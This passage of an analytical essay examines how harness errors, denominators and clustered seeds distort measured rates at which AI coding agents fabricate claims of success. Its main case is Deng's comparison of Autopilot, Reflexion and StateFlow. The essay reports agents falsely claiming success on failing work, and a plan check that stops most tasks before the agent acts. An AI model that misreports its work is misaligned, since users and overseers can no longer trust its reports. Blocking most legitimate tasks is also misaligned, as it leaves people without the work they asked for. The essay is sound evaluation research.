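The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested six models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which suggests that reporting got worse. But misleading reviews fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Users who want to know how often a review will mislead them need the share of all runs, while the share of incomplete reviews shows how well agents report gaps.

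Deng's results also change with the denominator. StateFlow's 263 fabrication verdicts are 25% of its runs, 35% of its failures and 47% of its claims of success. Reflexion's 85 are only 8% of its runs but 48% of its claims of success. Before any correction for artifacts, a user therefore has about as much reason to doubt a claim of success from Reflexion as one from StateFlow.

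## How mislabelled verdicts change a comparison between systems

People mostly use fabrication rates to choose between systems. An error that raises two systems' rates equally doesn't affect that choice, but a smaller error in only one system's rate can reverse it.

### The bias in an observed rate

Let T be the number of true fabrications in N valid runs. Let A be the number of fabrication verdicts that are wrong, and M the number of true fabrications that the harness recorded under some other verdict. The harness then reports T + A − M fabrications, so

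observed rate = T/N + A/N − M/N

If 80 of 1,000 runs contain true fabrications, and the harness misses 10 of them but counts 30 artifacts as fabrications, it reports 100 fabrications, or 10% instead of 8%. It mislabels 40 runs, but the errors partly cancel, so the count is off by only 20. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives a real example, in which a model judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These 24 errors moved the estimated rate by only 4 percentage points.

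For two systems, the formula becomes

observed difference = true difference + (A₁ − M₁)/N₁ − (A₂ − M₂)/N₂

The errors cancel only if A − M, as a share of runs, is the same for both systems. Using one harness for both doesn't ensure this, even if the harness is equally error-prone with each. Let s be the probability that it labels a true fabrication correctly, and c the probability that it correctly withholds the label from any other run. If F is the true rate, the expected observed rate is

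sF + (1 − c)(1 − F) = (s + c − 1)F + (1 − c)

If a harness flags a share s of true fabrications and clears a share c of all other outputs, a system with a true fabrication rate of p gets a reported rate of (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relationship for model judges. When s and c are the same for two systems, subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the 1 − c term and leaves the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. For example, if s is 0.90, c is 0.95 and the true rates are 10% and 30%, the harness reports 13.5% and 30.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.

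Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients in a trial are misclassified as having responded to treatment or not. According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, equal misclassification in both groups biases the result towards no difference, provided it is independent of other errors. If the error probabilities differ between the groups, the measured difference can shrink, grow or change sign.

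### Why the errors are rarely equal

Deng ran each system through its own driver script and used a different rule to read each system's claims. A bug in one script therefore affects only one system, and a bug in shared code may affect only the systems that use it. For example, the launch failure that gave Reflexion and StateFlow fabrication rates of 100% did not affect Autopilot.

Faults in the surrounding services can be just as uneven. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a timing error in which a model server received requests before it had registered the model. The software treated the resulting errors as permanent skips and lost about 20% of the episodes in the affected batches. Shared container storage also let edits from one experimental condition appear in another's evaluation. The researchers corrected both faults before analysing the results.

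The same labelling rule can also affect systems differently. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three agent programs and found that each had its own way of failing, whichever model it ran. Goose tended to stop cleanly and report that it was stuck. OpenCode more often ran out of time, and OpenHands-SDK either accepted a plausible wrong answer or used up its turns. If Goose's clean stops return exit code 0, a harness that treats that code as a claim of success would label Goose's reports of being stuck as fabrications. The same rule would label OpenCode's timeouts as honest stalls.

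A faulty test can distort a comparison even if it rejects both systems' correct work equally often. In Deng's harness, StateFlow claimed success on 98% of its passing work and Reflexion on 32%. At those rates, if the test wrongly rejected 50 correct patches from each system, StateFlow would receive 49 false fabrication labels and Reflexion 16. With 1,050 runs per system, that difference alone would create a gap of about 3 percentage points in their fabrication rates.

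### The results of the 3,150 runs

Deng reports these results after repairing the launch failure:

| System | True success | Fabrication | Honest stall | Underclaim | Fabrication rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 928 | 32 | 0.95% | 0.38–1.62% |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 674 | 199 | 8.10% | 6.48–9.81% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 488 | 6 | 25.05% | 22.48–27.62% |

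Autopilot's row uses the corrected count of 80 true successes instead of the printed 85. Autopilot succeeded on 26.67% of the 300 trap runs, which is 80 runs, and on none of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs.

Nearly all of the gap in fabrication verdicts comes from SWE-bench Lite, where Autopilot, Reflexion and StateFlow had 5, 77 and 253 in 750 runs each. On the traps, they had 5, 8 and 10 in 300 runs each. The interval for the difference between Autopilot and StateFlow on the traps runs from −4.33 to +1.00 percentage points, and Deng says the trap results show no reliable difference.

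Most of the verdicts also come from one model, which Deng calls F2. It is a small model from a leading developer's range, and Deng considers it the strongest of the three.

| Model | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 10 of 350 | 78 of 350 | 226 of 350 |
| M1 | 0 of 350 | 4 of 350 | 14 of 350 |
| M2 | 0 of 350 | 3 of 350 | 23 of 350 |

StateFlow had 226 fabrication verdicts with F2. It had only 10 on traps, so at least 216 of the 226 came from SWE-bench Lite, where it made 250 runs with F2 (86%). The headline difference therefore comes mainly from one model on 50 tasks, and the other two models add little to it.

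### Fabrications per claim

Reflexion and StateFlow look almost the same when measured per claim instead of per run. The table shows why by separating claims on passing work from claims on failing work.

| System | Claims on passing work | Claims on failing work | False share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 of 112 (71%) | 10 of 938 (1%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Reflexion | 92 of 291 (32%) | 85 of 759 (11%) | 85 of 177 (48%) |
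| StateFlow | 293 of 299 (98%) | 263 of 751 (35%) | 263 of 556 (47%) |

Reflexion and StateFlow each produced passing work in about 28% of runs. Each was about 2.8 times as likely to claim success on passing work as on failing work, so their claims are about equally informative. But Reflexion made about a third as many claims of success as StateFlow, so it had roughly a third as many fabrications and correct claims.

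That pattern could be Reflexion's real behavior or an artifact of the completion string that Deng's harness reads. The harness would also have produced these figures if it had missed about two thirds of Reflexion's claims, whether or not the work passed. Suppose Reflexion really claimed success on 98% of its passing work, as StateFlow did, and the harness missed the same share of its claims on failing work. Its 85 fabrications would then become about 263, the same as StateFlow's. Nothing in the preprint rules this out, but checking a sample of Reflexion's final messages could.

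The false share of claims is the safer measure when a harness may have missed claims at random, because the missing claims reduce the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion and leave the share unchanged. Faulty tests and invented claims can still distort it.

Autopilot does much better on this measure, but its 11% also combines two very different results. Five of its 85 claims on the traps were false (6%), as were all five of its success claims on SWE-bench Lite. Five claims are too few for a reliable rate, but they give no reason to trust Autopilot's claims to have fixed real bugs.

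### Runs that stopped before the agent acted

Deng treats StateFlow as an ablation of Autopilot, meaning a version with one component removed to measure that component's effect. StateFlow has Autopilot's finite-state machine but lacks its gate, so Deng attributes the 24.1-point gap to the gate.

Autopilot's plan check stopped 866 of its 1,050 runs, or 82%, before the agent did anything. StateFlow has no such check, so the gap combines the effects of the plan check, the gate, and any effect of the different claim rules.

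Based on the published totals, most of those stops happened on SWE-bench Lite. Autopilot had 745 honest stalls there, which leaves 183 on the traps. Even if the check caused every trap stall, it must have stopped at least 683 of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs (91%). At most 67 of those runs attempted a repair, of which five ended in fabrication and none succeeded.

StateFlow could have matched Autopilot's headline fabrication rate without any gate, simply by refusing every SWE-bench Lite task. Its only fabrications would then have been the 10 on traps, or 10 in 1,050 runs, the same as Autopilot's result. It would also have kept all its successes on the traps.

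The check may have stopped so many runs because of how it handles bug reports. It extracts the name of every Python file in the goal and fails any plan that omits one. If the goal contains words such as "raises", the plan must also mention errors or rejection. A typical bug report may quote an error message that lists several files, most of which need no change. If Deng gave the system the full report as its goal, a sensible plan to edit one file could fail. In the earlier 35-run pilot, which had no SWE-bench tasks, the check blocked only 14 runs.

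Deng also argues that the gate must be responsible because the two weaker models never fabricated under Autopilot. On this account, they couldn't write code plausible enough to pass the check. But the check reads the plan, not the code. Ten of F2's 350 runs ended in fabrications, so the check can have stopped at most 340. It must therefore have stopped at least 526 of the weaker models' 700 runs (75%) before they could write any code to misreport.

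None of this makes the low fabrication rate false. Someone who wants an unattended system to avoid false reports may accept one that refuses most tasks. But the experiment doesn't show how much the gate contributes to that rate. Measuring that would take four versions of Autopilot, with the plan check and the gate each switched on or off. An easier first step is to count StateFlow's fabrications on the 184 combinations of task, model and seed that passed Autopilot's plan check. Deng has released a report for every run, so this needs no new experiment, though it wouldn't remove the difference in claim rules.

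Counting the three rejected runs marked "done" as fabrications instead of honest stalls would have a much smaller effect, raising the false share of Autopilot's claims from 11% to 14%. Even if the 12 runs with unreadable status files were also fabrications, Autopilot's fabrication rate per run would be 2.4%, still well below Reflexion's.

### How many verdicts would have to be wrong

A break-even count is the number of a system's fabrication verdicts that would have to be artifacts to erase its gap with another system. StateFlow has 263 fabrication verdicts, and its break-even count is 178 (68%) against Reflexion and 253 (96%) against Autopilot. These counts are right only if the other system's verdict count is correct.

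*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) includes the same kind of calculation for three comparisons with 600 labels each. Erasing the differences would take 7, 21 and 50 changed labels. Erasing Deng's gap between StateFlow and Reflexion would take 178 changes among the two systems' 2,100 labels, or 8.5%, which is close to the 8.3% (50 of 600) needed in the last of the three comparisons.

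The count is reassuring about isolated mistakes, such as a file in the wrong folder, but much less so about a fault in a script, which can change every label for a system at once. In the launch failure, one command-line option caused 2,100 false verdicts.

A few faulty tests can't erase StateFlow's lead over Reflexion on SWE-bench Lite. StateFlow's 253 fabrication verdicts average about five per task, so faulty tests would have to account for every verdict on about 35 of the 50 tasks. The verdicts are also widely spread, since at least 216 come from F2 and must cover at least 44 tasks, because each task has only five seeds.

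Missed claims could also explain the gap between StateFlow and Reflexion. Their fabrication counts would be equal if the harness had missed a claim of success in 178 (26%) of Reflexion's 674 honest stalls. They would also be equal if 100 of StateFlow's fabrications were artifacts and the harness had missed 78 fabrications by Reflexion. The gap with Autopilot is harder to explain this way, because Autopilot has only 62 stalls in which the agent could have claimed anything.

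### What the confidence intervals measure

Deng calculates the intervals with a paired bootstrap. Each unit is one combination of task, model and seed, together with all three systems' verdicts on it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw 1,050 units at random from the original 1,050, returning each to the pool, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between two systems' fabrication rates in this new set.
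3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the verdicts together is useful because a hard task is hard for every system. If dᵢ is the difference between two systems on unit i, the standard error of the average difference over n units is

SE = √(Var(d)/n)

as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out. When the systems tend to succeed and fail together, the dᵢ vary less and the interval is narrower.

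Deng's bootstrap treats five seeds of one task as independent, which is a weakness. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives separate formulas for clustered data, where observations fall into related groups. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) says that resampling only individual attempts can "dramatically understate uncertainty".

The remedy is to draw whole tasks and keep every run of a task together. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this for its main results, and so does *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office-work agents. A pilot for ClawsBench found a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. Compared with independent runs, m runs per task with correlation ρ increase the standard error by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Five runs per task with a correlation of 0.48 would make the interval 1.7 times as wide.

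The next table applies two harsher assumptions to Deng's intervals. In the third column, the five seeds are identical and count as one run. In the fourth, all 15 runs of a task (three models with five seeds each) count as one, which is a rough worst case because the models behaved so differently.

| Difference in fabrication rate | Published interval | Five seeds as one | Fifteen runs as one |
|---|---|---|---|
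| Autopilot minus StateFlow, −24.1 points | −26.8 to −21.4 | −30.1 to −18.1 | −34.4 to −13.8 |
| Autopilot minus Reflexion, −7.1 points | −8.9 to −5.4 | −11.0 to −3.3 | −13.8 to −0.5 |

Random variation therefore doesn't explain the gaps, even though the published intervals are probably too narrow. The problem is worse for small counts. Autopilot's ten fabrications all occurred with F2, five on traps and five on SWE-bench Lite, so they could come from two tasks that failed on all five seeds. If so, resampling whole tasks would give an interval of roughly 0 to 2.4%, wider than the published 0.38–1.62%.

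The bootstrap also fails when every run has the same outcome. Deng gives the weaker models' rate under Autopilot as 0.00%, with an interval from 0.00% to 0.00%, because no resample of 350 zeros can contain a one. A standard approximation puts the upper limit for no events in n independent runs at 3/n, which is 0.9% here. Using the 70 tasks as n instead of the 350 runs raises the limit to 4.3%.

These intervals don't account for systematic errors. In the first version of the experiment, all 1,050 StateFlow runs received a fabrication verdict even though the system had never started. Every resample would therefore have given a rate of exactly 100%, and the interval would have had zero width. More seeds would have made the false result look more certain. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the general point that a systematic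 error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

### An invented audit of StateFlow

Checking a sample by hand can detect artifacts that a bootstrap can't. Suppose an auditor draws 50 of StateFlow's 263 fabrication verdicts at random and finds that 10 are artifacts. The estimated artifact share p is 20%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

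With 20% of 50 verdicts mislabelled, the 95% Wilson interval for the mislabelled share is 11% to 33%. Multiplying StateFlow's observed rate of 25.05% by the share of verdicts that are not mislabelled gives an adjusted rate of 20%, with a range from 17% to 22%.

This range covers only the uncertainty about the artifact share. It is also too narrow if several of the sampled verdicts come from one task with a faulty test, so the auditor should spread the sample over as many tasks as possible.

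StateFlow would still look much worse than Reflexion, whose rate is 8.1%, but the comparison isn't fair until the auditor has checked Reflexion too. Suppose the auditor reads 100 of the 674 Reflexion runs scored as honest stalls and finds false claims of success in 10. That adds about 67 fabrications and raises Reflexion's rate to 14.5%. The Wilson interval for 10 in 100 is 5.5% to 17.4%, so Reflexion's rate could be from 12% to 19%. The gap between the two systems falls from 17 points to about 5.5, and their ranges overlap. Checking only the fabrication verdicts would have missed most of that change.

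It is tempting to audit one system and apply the correction to all of them. The bias formula can be solved for the true rate:

F = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges, with s and c estimated from a hand-checked sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a correction measured on one system applies to another only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Deng's separate scripts and claim rules make equal error rates a poor assumption.

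Correcting each system separately avoids the assumption but needs more checked examples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* corrected two experimental conditions separately, using an audit of 288 rows. The interval for their difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to show which was higher. With very few checked examples, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labels for estimating c, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

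### The same outputs under different rules

Masters and colleagues tested how much scoring choices can change a comparison. They applied different published scoring rules to archived model outputs, without rerunning any model.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | Evaluation script or answer extraction | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | Evaluation script or answer extraction | 1.0 point |
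| BrowseComp, web research questions | Fixed rules or a model judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench, customer-service tasks | Final database state or the tool calls made | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | Definition of a pass | 20.9 points |

The largest change came from using a different pass criterion, not from grading error. On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of submissions passed if they had to beat the median competitor, and 13.3% passed if they had to earn a gold medal. The two criteria measure different things, so each score should be reported with its criterion.

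The τ-bench result is closer to the problem of false fabrication labels. Changing the grader there reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas repairing Terminal-Bench moved no system by more than three places. One kind of grader checks whether the database ended in the right state, and another compares the agent's tool calls with an expected list. An agent that reaches the right state by an unexpected route can pass the first and fail the second. If it also reports that it has finished, a harness using the first grader records a true success, and one using the second records a fabrication.

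How the software handles a failure can also change a score. Masters and colleagues traced what four widely used programs would do if a container timed out during a SWE-bench test. The official program counts the timeout as a failure. A second program may retry and record a pass. The other two can leave the task out of the submitted file, which removes it from the denominator. If two systems' results came from different programs, a comparison of their scores would therefore reflect these rules as well as the systems' abilities.

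A real difference between agent programs can also reverse a ranking. *When Agents Fail* found that changing the agent program could change which model scored higher on the same benchmark. Those results came from new runs, so the agents may have behaved differently, whereas Masters and colleagues rescored fixed outputs. To tell whether behaviour or scoring explains a reversal in a published comparison, someone has to apply one scoring rule to the stored outputs of every system.
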